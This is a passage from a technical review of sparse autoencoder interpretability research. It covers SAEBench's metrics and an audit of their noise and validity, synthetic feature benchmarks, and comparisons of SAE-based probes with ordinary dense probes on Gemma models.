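The evidence is much stronger for the narrower claim that autointerp and probing scores alone don't show that an ordinary SAE has found the model's features. A restricted SAE can get a high autointerp score, and random detectors can do moderately well at probing. But training improved reconstruction in every comparison and the other scores in most. As with the random transformers, near-equal scores don't show that the ordinary SAE found nothing.

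The same problem affects Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion about TopK. They found that restricted versions also scored close to ordinary TopK SAEs on Gemma, and took this as a sign that TopK's success with planted features was an artefact of the artificial data. But that inference relies on the scores they consider insufficient, which can't show whether TopK recovered many of Gemma's features or hardly any.

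Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the paper by December 2026, but related work bears on parts of it. Chanin (2026) reports in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that SAEBench scores are noisier and worse at separating good SAEs from bad ones than researchers had assumed, which could account for some of the near-ties. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of SAEs for images, trains SAEs with random decoders alongside ordinary ones.

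Korznikov and colleagues now recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three restricted versions on the same data, evaluate them on every score used to support the design, and use several seeds where possible. They also advise reading the gaps score by score rather than reducing them to a single pass or fail. Training each SAE takes about 12 hours on one NVIDIA A100 graphics processor, which is manageable for many academic groups.

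## What does SAEBench measure, and how far can its scores be trusted?

Korznikov and colleagues took their probing and editing scores from *SAEBench*, the standard set of tests for SAEs. A gap of a few hundredths on one of these scores is meaningful only if the score has little enough noise and actually measures SAE quality. Until 2026, nobody had checked either condition for the whole set.

Before SAEBench, new SAE designs were usually justified by lower reconstruction error at the same L0, but nobody had shown that small improvements in this error made an SAE more useful. In the extreme, an SAE with unlimited latents and an L0 of 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own latent, yet it would explain nothing. Autointerp scores seldom distinguished one design from another.

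The *SAEBench* team released a first version in December 2024 and published the finished benchmark at the ICML conference in 2025. Most of the team were independent researchers or worked at Decode Research, and others were at University College London, MATS and Anthropic. They trained more than 200 SAEs, mostly for the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. They covered seven designs: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, Gated and P-anneal, which gradually changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training.

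### The eight scores

One of the benchmark's eight scores, called loss recovered, still measures reconstruction. Suppose a language model has a loss of 2.5 with its own activations, 12.5 when the activations at one layer are all set to zero, and 2.7 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces that layer's activations. The score is (12.5 − 2.7) / (12.5 − 2.5), or 0.98. It looks nearly perfect partly because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much.

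In the autointerp test, GPT-4o-mini explains 1,000 latents and then predicts which of 14 passages make each one fire. Ten of the passages are random and four come from text where the latent fired. If the score is the share of correct predictions, a judge that answered "no" every time would get about 10 out of 14, or 0.71, and a score of 0.8 would be only about 0.09 higher.

Sparse probing covers 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, on professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. Each task has 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples, and the main results use a single latent per task. On Gemma 2 2B, all the SAEs scored clearly higher than single coordinates of the residual stream, which scored 0.65, but the SAEs' scores fell within a narrow range.

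The absorption score uses the first-letter test and the projection method described earlier. RAVEL tests whether an edit can change the model's output for Paris's country to Japan while leaving its output for the language spoken there as French. For comparison, a method trained with labels to find the best directions for these edits scored 0.87.

The unlearning score measures whether an SAE can be used to remove dangerous biology knowledge from a model. SAEBench finds latents that fire often on biology text and rarely on Wikipedia, and sets them to negative values whenever they fire. It then takes the lowest accuracy on dangerous biology questions among the settings that keep accuracy on unrelated subjects above 99%. Gemma 2 2B did well enough on only one existing test of this kind for unlearning to be measured.

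The other two scores, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), were new. Both set latents to zero instead of raising them to high values. Raising a few latents can change a model's output even when many others carry the same concept, but zeroing removes a concept only if the researcher has found nearly all the latents that carry it.

### Removing a bias from a probe

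SCR tests whether an SAE keeps two concepts, such as gender and profession, in separate latents:

1. The researchers take short biographies of professors and nurses and build a biased set that contains only male professors and female nurses.
2. They train a linear probe on this set to recognise the profession. Gender predicts profession perfectly here, so the probe learns to use both.
3. They train another probe to recognise gender and pick the latents that contribute most to it, 20 of them in the main results.
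4. They set those latents to zero. In practice, this subtracts the latents' contributions from the original activation, so the SAE's reconstruction error can't affect the result.
5. They test the biased probe on a balanced set, with men and women in both professions.

The score compares the improvement with the largest one possible:

SCR = (accuracy after zeroing − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

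If the biased probe gets 60% of the balanced set right, an unbiased one gets 95%, and zeroing the gender latents raises the biased probe to 74%, the score is 14 / 35, or 0.40. The score will be low if gender is spread over hundreds of latents, because zeroing 20 leaves most of it in place. It will also be low if the gender latents contain information about professions, because zeroing them also removes information the probe needs. The full test has four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories. In the product pairs, whether a review is positive or negative takes the place of gender.

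### Damaging one probe and sparing the others

SCR needs pairs of concepts that can be made to occur together. TPP needs only a set of labelled classes, for example accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers:

1. The researchers train one probe for each profession.
2. They pick the latents that contribute most to the accountant probe and set them to zero.
3. They measure how much accuracy each of the five probes loses.
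4. They repeat this for the other professions.

TPP = average loss of the targeted probe − average loss of the other probes

If the accountant probe's accuracy falls from 95% to 80% and the other probes lose one percentage point on average, the accountant class contributes 0.15 − 0.01 = 0.14 to the score. The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, which would give a good SAE a negative score. An SAE with one latent for "person with an office job" would score poorly, because zeroing that latent would lower the accuracy of several probes at once.

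### Better reconstruction, worse separation

With fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK reconstructed best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. This ranking was a poor guide to the other scores. Matryoshka SAEs, fifth on reconstruction, came first on five of the eight scores (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP) with between 40 and 200 active latents, though a summary on the *SAEBench* website ranks them only near the top on sparse probing. The team reports that hierarchical designs (here, Matryoshka) led by 30 to 40% on scores such as SCR and absorption. Above 200 active latents, the lead often disappeared.

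The rankings of other designs also depended on the metric. Gated SAEs recovered more of the model's loss than P-anneal SAEs but had more absorption. ReLU SAEs were the worst at reconstruction, but the largest ones, with an L0 above 200, were the best of all at single-latent probing.

Larger dictionaries improved autointerp scores and reconstruction in every design. In most designs they also increased absorption and lowered SCR scores, but Matryoshka SAEs generally improved on SCR and got only slightly worse on absorption. Absorption and SCR also worsened with dictionary size in the Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to a million latents.

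*SAEBench* suggests that feature splitting is the likely cause of the decline in larger dictionaries, since a concept that has split into many narrow latents is harder to remove by zeroing 20 of them. Another possible explanation is that 20 latents are a smaller fraction of a larger dictionary. *SAEBench* tested this by zeroing up to 500 latents, and most designs still got worse as they grew. ReLU SAEs improved, but they started from the lowest SCR scores. Every SAE was trained on 500 million tokens, which is about 122,000 per latent for the smallest dictionaries and 7,600 for the largest. Undertraining may therefore explain some of the decline, although the large Matryoshka SAEs were trained on the same number of tokens and didn't decline.

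On Pythia 160M, Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage on SCR. The team attributes this to the model's small size, which they say makes its representations of professions and demographics too weak for the test to work. That is plausible, but the evidence for the Matryoshka lead still comes mainly from one language model, Gemma.

Training details can also change how designs compare. In December 2024, the *SAEBench* team reported that ReLU SAEs had less absorption than newer designs. After the team improved its training method for ReLU SAEs, the new ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. The earlier ones had probably scored well because many of their latents never fired.

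The *SAEBench* team also ran some of the tests on SAEs for a randomly initialised Pythia 1B, following Heap and colleagues. SAEs for the trained model scored only slightly higher on autointerp but much higher on sparse probing and SCR, so the tests with labelled concepts distinguished the two networks. Part of that gap comes from the activations, since a probe on the full residual stream reached 94% on the trained model and 84% on the random one. The SAEs for the random model scored higher on TPP, but the team advised against reading this as a fault in TPP, because the probes on the random model started from a much lower accuracy.

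### How much a score changes when the SAE doesn't

In May 2026, Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench who had helped build its absorption score, published an audit of the benchmark. He tested all of its quality measures except absorption and unlearning. He also tested a newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five and comes from a study that compared SAEs with ordinary probes.

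He began by scoring one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents five times, changing only the random seed of the test. The seed affects matters such as which examples the test draws and how its probes train. Since the SAE is the same each time, any variation is noise:

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
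| Probing, five datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Probing, five datasets, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column applies when someone scores two SAEs once each. For single-latent probing on five datasets, each score has a standard deviation of 0.009. The difference between two such scores varies more, by √2 × 0.009, or 0.0127. If the 0.009 were exact, 95% of chance differences would lie within 1.96 times that figure. It is an estimate from only five runs, so Chanin uses the larger multiplier of 2.776, from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

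2.776 × √2 × 0.009 ≈ 0.035

In the study by Korznikov and colleagues, the trained SAE beat the frozen decoder by 0.029 on this score, which is more than the test's own noise would normally produce. The gap would be within the noise if they had scored one SAE of each kind once, but they compared averages of three, and averaging reduces noise. By Chanin's formula, the threshold for such averages is 2.776 × √(2/3) × 0.009, or about 0.020. (His text gives a smaller multiple, which matches the case where the standard deviation is known exactly and lowers the threshold to 0.014.)

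The gap is still uncertain, mostly because scores differ between training runs. The ordinary SAEs' scores had a standard deviation of 0.026 across training seeds, and test noise of 0.009 would account for only about an eighth of that variance (0.009² / 0.026²). A less noisy test would therefore leave most of the uncertainty in place. The test noise for these SAEs may also be different, since the 0.009 figure comes from another SAE and Chanin measured 0.004 for a smaller one from the same collection.

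Noise is a much bigger problem for TPP. At 20 latents, the setting in the main *SAEBench* results, the Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.045 with a standard deviation of 0.016, so the smallest reliable difference, 0.063, is larger than the score itself. SCR at 20 latents is steadier, with a score of 0.263 and a standard deviation of 0.008. A 30% lead on a score of that size would be about 0.08, well above the smallest reliable difference of 0.031, so this kind of noise probably doesn't explain the Matryoshka result on SCR.

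Fixing the random seed and comparing many SAEs at once both make noise in the scores easy to overlook. A fixed seed gives the same score each time, as the benchmark's designers wanted, but the score still depends on which seed someone chose. Comparing seven designs involves 21 pairs, so even if all seven were equally good, about one pair on average would differ by more than a 95% threshold.

RAVEL averages two scores, one for changing the target attribute and one for sparing the others. Each score had a standard deviation of nearly 0.02 across runs, about 18 times that of their average. The average must have stayed steady because the two scores moved in almost exactly opposite directions, so that runs whose edits worked more often also did more damage to the other attributes.

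### Scores that fall as training continues

A good metric should improve as an SAE trains. *SAEBench* reported in 2024 that its scores did so on average. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, autointerp and RAVEL's average all improved. TPP improved when he zeroed up to ten latents but declined in all four SAEs when he zeroed 50 or more. SCR at its standard setting of ten latents declined in both BatchTopK SAEs, and the larger decline was 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the run.

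Chanin takes a decline in a score as a sign that it is responding to something other than quality. But SCR scores could also fall because the SAE is getting worse at keeping concepts together. The *SAEBench* team noted that absorption increases with training, and when specific latents absorb part of a general concept, zeroing ten latents removes less of it. Consistent with this explanation, the decline at ten latents appeared in the BatchTopK SAEs but not in the Matryoshka ones, which have less absorption. The trend alone can't show which interpretation is correct.

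Researchers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike than BatchTopK and Matryoshka. For a harder test, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many smaller dictionaries each training step used. He trained each version with three seeds and split the variation in every score into differences between versions, differences between seeds, and changes from one point in training to the next. In simulations of pure noise, the share due to the version exceeded 20% in fewer than one in 1,000 trials, so he counted a score as reliable if that share was above 20%.

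Only seven of 34 scores passed. Three of them measure reconstruction and largely overlap, and a fourth is the share of latents that ever fire. The other three are RAVEL's average and the 113-dataset probing scores with one and with five latents. For single-latent probing on five datasets, the version explained 5% of the variation and the training seed explained 71%, so a ranking of these SAEs from a single run of that test would mostly reflect the seed.

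The count of 34 makes the benchmark look somewhat worse than it is, because 14 of the entries are SCR and TPP with different numbers of latents. The test also assumes that the four versions differ in quality. If they are about equally good, a score isn't flawed for failing to separate them. Chanin lists nine scores that ranked a different version first with each seed, but he adds that this proves little, because three random picks from four versions would all differ 38% of the time.

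The scores agreed more when the SAEs differed more. On the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.44. On the four similar SAEs it was 0.08, so which SAE ranked best would have depended largely on which score was used.

### A model with 16,384 known features

Testing whether a score measures the right thing requires SAEs whose quality is already known, which in practice means using artificial data. Repeat runs and training curves can't settle this question. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a standard set of such data that is larger and more realistic than the earlier toy examples. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. They estimate that a billion features in Gemma 2 2B would be about as crowded.

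The program creates each activation as follows:

1. It draws a random number for every feature, with some of the numbers correlated, and a feature fires if its number passes a threshold. The thresholds make the most common feature fire about 40% of the time and the rarest about 0.05%.
2. It applies a hierarchy. There are 128 trees, each with one feature at the top and three further levels of four branches, so a tree has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features and the trees together have 10,880. A child can fire only with its parent, and only one child of each parent can fire at a time.
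3. It gives every firing feature a strength, which for a child depends partly on the parent's strength.
4. It multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, along with a constant offset.

Researchers then train an SAE with 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the number of true features, because SAEs trained on real language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. They can compare the SAE's decoder vectors with the true feature directions, and check whether each latent fires on the same inputs as the feature it matches best.

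Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test. Every feature is a straight direction by design, so an SAE that fails here is unlikely to work on a real model, while success is weaker evidence that it would. No design they tried came close to perfect. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents by both comparisons despite poor reconstruction, as they had on Gemma. But they recovered almost nothing in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, where features were independent. Two-thirds of the features in SynthSAEBench belong to a hierarchy, the structure Matryoshka SAEs are designed for. The ranking evidently depends on the structure the experimenter gives the data, so the agreement with Gemma is encouraging only to the extent that Gemma's features also form hierarchies.

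### Fitting the leftovers

The data also showed a weakness in Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time rather than computing them all at once as an ordinary encoder does. A Matching Pursuit SAE finds the decoder vector that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on what remains until it has made k choices.

In the earlier example with three directions, an ordinary SAE missed feature 2 in the activation 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.5, 0.87) and had a squared error of 0.75. Matching Pursuit first picks d₁ at strength 1.5 and subtracts it, which leaves (0, 0.87). The best fit to that remainder is d₂, at strength 0.75. After these two steps, it has found both features and the squared error has fallen to 0.19.

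This improves reconstruction, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the gain came from exploiting superposition noise, the overlap between feature directions, without learning the true features. With thousands of directions in 768 dimensions, some decoder vector will always overlap a little with the remainder. Choosing that vector lowers the error even if its feature is absent, and training then adjusts the dictionary to suit such choices. On language models, Matching Pursuit SAEs had also reconstructed well but scored poorly on *SAEBench*.

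The finding helps to explain why the simple encoder has been hard to improve on, although in theory it can't always find the best latents. But one slower search, the alternating method in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, recovered known features better than the SAEs it started from, though on different artificial data.

### Do the scores track the truth?

For his last test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs at seven levels of L0. He built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP, with known features in place of professions and genders. Autointerp needs text and RAVEL needs a language model, so he couldn't include them. He then checked whether each score ranked the SAEs in the same order as their average similarity to the true directions. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order:

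| Score | Few latents | 100 latents | 500 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 (10 latents) | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 (10 latents) | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| Probing for single features | +0.49 (16 latents) | – | – |
| Probing for combinations of features | +0.87 (16 latents) | – | – |

Sparse probing did well, especially when a concept was a combination such as "capital L or lowercase l". On single features, the test was too easy to separate good SAEs from mediocre ones, because almost every SAE was more than 99% accurate with 16 latents even though their true similarities ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

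No setting of TPP passed both this test and the previous one. With ten latents, its score rose during training but was unrelated to the truth, and with 500 it tracked the truth but fell during training. The ten-latent score was also more closely related to quality when the targets were features too rare for the SAE to have learned (+0.42). That should have been impossible if TPP measured what the SAE had separated.

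Chanin rejects SCR even though its correlation at ten latents, 0.65, was higher than that of probing for single features. One reason is that 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE made from the true directions and strengths. The correlation also turned negative at 50 latents and above, and it depended on incidental settings. In a slightly larger group of SAEs, changing the batch size used to train the probes from 16 to 64 reduced it from 0.79 to 0.54.

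He repeated the tests on three variants of the data, in which features fired more often, less often or at more variable strengths. SCR's correlation among the trained SAEs ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. TPP's correlation was between 0.65 and 0.77 on all three variants, compared with 0.18 for the same kinds of SAE on the original data. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, plus three deliberately broken ones and the perfect one, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Even so, TPP's failure on the original data may be partly due to that data.

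Chanin advises against using either score. That is sound advice for TPP, which is too noisy to use at the usual settings. SCR is no better with more than 20 latents, but the main *SAEBench* comparison used exactly 20, where SCR's correlation with the truth was still positive. The audit therefore doesn't overturn the lead of Matryoshka SAEs. That lead is also supported by RAVEL, which did well in the tests that could be applied to it, by the absorption score, which nobody has audited in this way, and by the direct comparison with known features.

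### A dictionary that nobody checks

The 113-dataset version of probing was the most reliable score in the audit apart from reconstruction. Chanin credits the larger number of datasets and the more careful tuning of its probes. Another of his experiments shows what this score leaves out. He took a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and shuffled its decoder vectors, so that each latent fired as before but added some other latent's direction to the reconstruction. He also made an SAE with random weights and the same L0. To save computation he used smaller versions of several tests, so these scores are comparable only with one another:

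| SAE | Probing, three datasets | Probing, newer version | Autointerp | SCR | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.208 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | −0.002 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | −0.002 | 0.291 |

Shuffling ruined the dictionary, and neither kind of probing registered it. Nor did autointerp. All three depend only on when latents fire. (TPP fell from 0.046 to 0.004, but with a standard deviation of 0.029 on the original, that drop is less certain than Chanin suggests.)

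The random SAE did worse on everything, which is reassuring, but it still got a respectable 0.744 on probing despite having learned nothing. That score fits the earlier finding that random detectors can do moderately well. The random SAE's autointerp score of 0.694 is close to the 0.71 a judge would get by always answering "no".

A high score on the best of these tests is therefore good evidence that an SAE contains useful detectors, but it is not evidence that the model uses the directions given by the SAE's decoder vectors. Among the scores Chanin audited, only RAVEL's average depends on the decoder and also reliably separated similar SAEs. SAEBench's version of RAVEL covers only facts about cities and Nobel laureates.

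## Do sparse autoencoders classify concepts better than ordinary probes?

SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with one another. Someone who wants to detect a concept can also train an ordinary probe directly on the model's raw activations. If an SAE's latents match concepts, using them should make detection easier, at least when labelled examples are scarce or misleading.

### Why a few latents might be enough

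An ordinary probe is called dense because it uses every number in the activation x. It is usually a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the concept is present as

p = σ(w·x + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training chooses the weights w and the offset b. In Gemma 2 9B, w has 3,584 entries. When there are fewer training examples than dimensions, some choice of w will almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Many choices fit equally well, and some of them rely on accidents of the sample. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

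A k-sparse probe extends the single-latent probes in SAEBench. It picks the k latents whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept, then fits a logistic regression to their activations. With k = 16, it fits 17 parameters, compared with 3,585 for an ordinary probe. If the SAE has a latent for basketball, a handful of examples should be enough to find it, a few wrong labels should hardly change its average activation, and it should keep working when the style of the text changes.

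This makes probing under difficult conditions a fair test. With plenty of clean data, the SAE gives little advantage, because it computes the latents from x and so can't add information that x lacks. Any advantage should appear when the data don't clearly determine a dense probe's weights.

However, fitting even a small number of weights involves searching through many latents. With one training example of each class, any latent that fires on only one of the two examples separates them perfectly. If about 100 latents fire on each example, nearly 200 latents could do this, most of them unrelated to the concept.

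### Testing the whole toolkit

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of this kind. The two lead authors were at MIT and did the work in the MATS programme. Their co-authors included Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind. The team collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, later used for the most reliable probing score in Chanin's audit. Some tasks are simple, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball. Others are hard, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence logically implies another.

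They took activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at the last token of each text, and trained five kinds of baseline on them:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the principal components of the activations
- k-nearest neighbours, which goes by the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network.

For the SAE probes, they used Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents, and set k to 16 or 128. They chose the SAEs with the highest L0 because these made better probes in a preliminary test, in which dictionary size hardly mattered. They scored the probes by AUC, the area under the ROC curve, where random guessing gives 0.5.

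Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes helps someone who already has the five baselines. They call this test the "quiver of arrows". For each task, they picked the method with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with only the baselines and once with the SAE probes included.

Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. Someone choosing between them by validation score would pick the SAE probe and get a test score 0.02 lower than the baseline's. Adding SAE probes to the available methods can therefore lower the test score, and this can also happen in practice.

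Two of the harder settings needed a different comparison, because the validation data no longer resembled the test data:

| Setting | What varied | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | nothing; up to 1,024 balanced training examples | baselines with and without SAE probes |
| Scarce data | from 2 to 1,024 training examples | baselines with and without SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | positives made up 5% to 95% of examples | baselines with and without SAE probes |
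| Label noise | up to half the training labels flipped | logistic regression against one SAE probe |
| Distribution shift | eight tasks with altered test texts | logistic regression against one SAE probe |

In the standard setting, the selection procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected no gain in this setting, but they also found no meaningful average improvement at any training-set size, class balance or level of label noise. In some of these conditions, the procedure chose SAE probes for as many as 40 tasks, so they did have a chance to improve the average.

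On the smallest training sets, most methods had a perfect validation score, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of the SAE. This made the test close to a direct comparison between an SAE probe and a baseline, and the SAE probe still had no average advantage. The team got the same results for scarce data, class imbalance and label noise on Llama 3.1 8B, though SAE probes did better on a few individual datasets.

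### A living room in French

Logistic regression generalised better overall than the SAE probe under distribution shift. This was perhaps where latents were most likely to help, because a dense probe can rely on any quirk of its training text, while a latent for the right concept should still fire when the quirks change. The team tested this by translating three tasks into another language, changing the names or substituting cartoon characters in three tasks about historical figures, and using existing harder versions of a grammar task and a logic task.

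One of the translated tasks is to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A single latent, whose explanation was about living rooms and parlours, had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. The team had the phrase translated into 15 languages and found that the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one. The explanation didn't mention that the latent responded mainly to the English phrase.

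Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether the SAE probes had relied on irrelevant latents. For three tasks, they had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their explanations seemed, then removed the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUC on altered text by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks but did not help on the third, so irrelevant latents explain only a small part of the drop. The explanations were also an unreliable guide to which latents were useful. In the living room task, the lowest-ranked latent, whose explanation was laboratory equipment, had the highest AUC on French text (0.648).

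### Advantages that disappeared

In an earlier post, the same team had reported more encouraging results, with some advantage for SAEs on very small or corrupted datasets. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how several apparent advantages shrank or vanished when Kantamneni and Engels improved the comparison.

One apparent advantage of SAE probes came from choosing the best method by its test score. Suppose five baselines and six SAE probes all have a true AUC of 0.80, and each test score has a random error of typically 0.02. The highest score will average about 0.823 among the five baselines and about 0.832 among all eleven methods, so adding the SAE probes appears to raise AUC by 0.009 even though they are no better. When Kantamneni and Engels chose by validation score instead, they could no longer reliably pick the better method on their noisiest datasets, and they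 concluded that the earlier wins were probably luck.

Another apparent advantage came from using the whole text instead of the last token. In 2024, an Anthropic team reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a dataset about biological weapons. The team used max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, and did the same with each coordinate of the raw activations for its baseline. Max-pooling suits latents much better than coordinates. If a concept corresponds to the first coordinate minus the second, a token at (3, 1) scores 2 and a token at (0, 4) scores −4. Max-pooling combines them into (3, 4), which scores −1, so the positive signal from the first token is lost.

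Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger baseline, with two learned directions, q and v:

score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), where the weights aₜ are softmax(xₜ · q)

The direction q determines how much each token counts, and v reads the concept from it. The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. The share of datasets on which SAE probes won changed with each comparison:

| SAE probe | Baseline | SAE wins |
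|---|---|---|
| last token | last token | 2.2% |
| max-pooled | last token | 19.6% |
| better of the two by validation | better of last-token and attention probes by validation | 8.7% |

In the middle row, the SAE reads more tokens than its competitor, which accounts for much of its gain. SAEs still win a few comparisons in the last row. The three percentages are consistent with 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, so the exact rates depend on very few cases. The paper, however, describes a sample of 60.

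Both SAEs and logistic regression on the raw activations picked out mislabelled sentences in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One SAE latent fired on ungrammatical sentences, and some sentences on which it disagreed with the labels were plainly mislabelled, such as "He will can go", which CoLA marks as grammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. SAEs seemed better at finding these errors, but the team also found mislabelled sentences when it examined the logistic regression's most confident disagreements with the labels.

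The single latent was more accurate than logistic regression on the quarter of sentences where the language models rejected the label. But the two had about the same accuracy over all sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the rest. The SAE was trained without the CoLA labels, which would make the latent less likely to reproduce their errors but no better at identifying grammatical sentences.

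In another dataset, a latent distinguished human text from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82 by firing mostly on punctuation. ChatGPT's texts there more often ended with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. The team then ran an ordinary probe for this task over more than two million tokens of general text to see whether it could reveal the same shortcut, and it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

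Kantamneni and Engels still found the SAE much easier to use for this work, because tools for browsing latents already exist. They also think their baseline would fail if the shortcut were only the second or third most important pattern. Unlike a dense probe, which blends everything it has learned into one direction, a sparse probe leaves a list of separate latents to inspect.

### Questions without answers

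"Living room" is a phrase, and a probe can often detect a phrase from the words alone. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, chose a more abstract concept, whether a model has enough information to answer a question. They searched Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,000 latents, using 2,000 passages with questions from SQuAD, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. They then tried the best latents on other kinds of question:

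- IDK, another set of passages and questions
- BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions
- equations in which a variable may have no stated value
- questions about the age of a person who may or may not be famous.

On held-out SQuAD questions at layer 31, the best latents had an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with about 0.9 for a dense probe. Both had mixed results on other datasets. Several latents and the dense probe did well on equations, and a few latents matched the probe on IDK. The SQuAD latents did badly on BoolQ. On the celebrity questions, the dense probe did badly and a few latents did considerably better. The dense probe's performance on new data also varied with the sample used to train it.

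When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found a latent with accuracy above 0.8 for every one. Searching on SQuAD usually didn't find these latents. They take this as a sign that good latents exist and that the search method needs work. But picking the best of 131,000 latents for each dataset can also turn up unrelated detectors, such as one for undefined variables and another for famous names, which wouldn't show that the SAE has a latent for answerability in general. Combining up to five latents raised accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single latent on new data.

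The main results use each latent's value before the SAE's activation function, so a latent can contribute to the classification even when that function would set it to zero. This tests the encoder's directions more than the sparse code that people interpret. Using the values after the activation function left fewer relevant latents but didn't change the overall result.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that dense probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even in prompts with new kinds of jailbreak. In their tests, probes that used about 20 SAE latents did well on familiar prompts but worse on new ones. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

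### Could a perfect SAE lose?

A commenter on the post by Kantamneni and Engels argued that a probe on SAE latents could do worse than a dense probe even if the SAE had found the right features. Suppose an SAE has found every feature the model uses, and the task is to classify whether the sum of 512 of them is above average. The features vary independently and contribute equally to the sum. A probe limited to 128 latents can account for only a quarter of the sum's variance, so its best estimate has a correlation of √(1/4) = 0.5 with the true sum. It would classify only about two-thirds of cases correctly. A dense probe could combine all 512 features, given enough data.

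The commenter also objected to using layer 20 for every task, especially as the team had chosen it for the baselines. If the model represents a concept clearly only at another layer, dense probes can still combine many weak signals at layer 20, while a few latents may not be enough. Someone replying agreed that this favours dense probes somewhat but doubted that it would make much difference. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that even the model's true features might offer only a mild advantage, and suggest repeating the test on models trained on board games, where researchers know what the features should be.

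It is therefore only weak evidence against latents being real features when a sparse probe on them classifies worse than a dense probe. The living room latent might be a real feature of Gemma that represents an English phrase, with only its label wrong. The dense probe's success shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses the probe's direction, since training can combine many features into a good classifier. When a sparse probe can't match the dense probe, the SAE has lost the information, spread it over too many latents, or made the relevant latents hard to find.

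The experiments on harmful intent give some evidence that the SAE loses information. Smith and colleagues trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction, which removes the limit on the number of latents. The AUC was lower than with a probe on the real activations, by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on new ones, so that SAE had left out something that helped a probe generalise. The team couldn't tell how much of the remaining gap came from the SAE's faults and how much from harmful intent being a complicated concept.

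These results count most strongly against the hope that SAEs can express the concepts people care about with only a few latents. Some latents closely match human labels, but a dense probe is usually the better choice for reliably detecting a concept people can already name. AxBench, another large benchmark, found a similar result on its own detection task.

### Looking for what nobody has named

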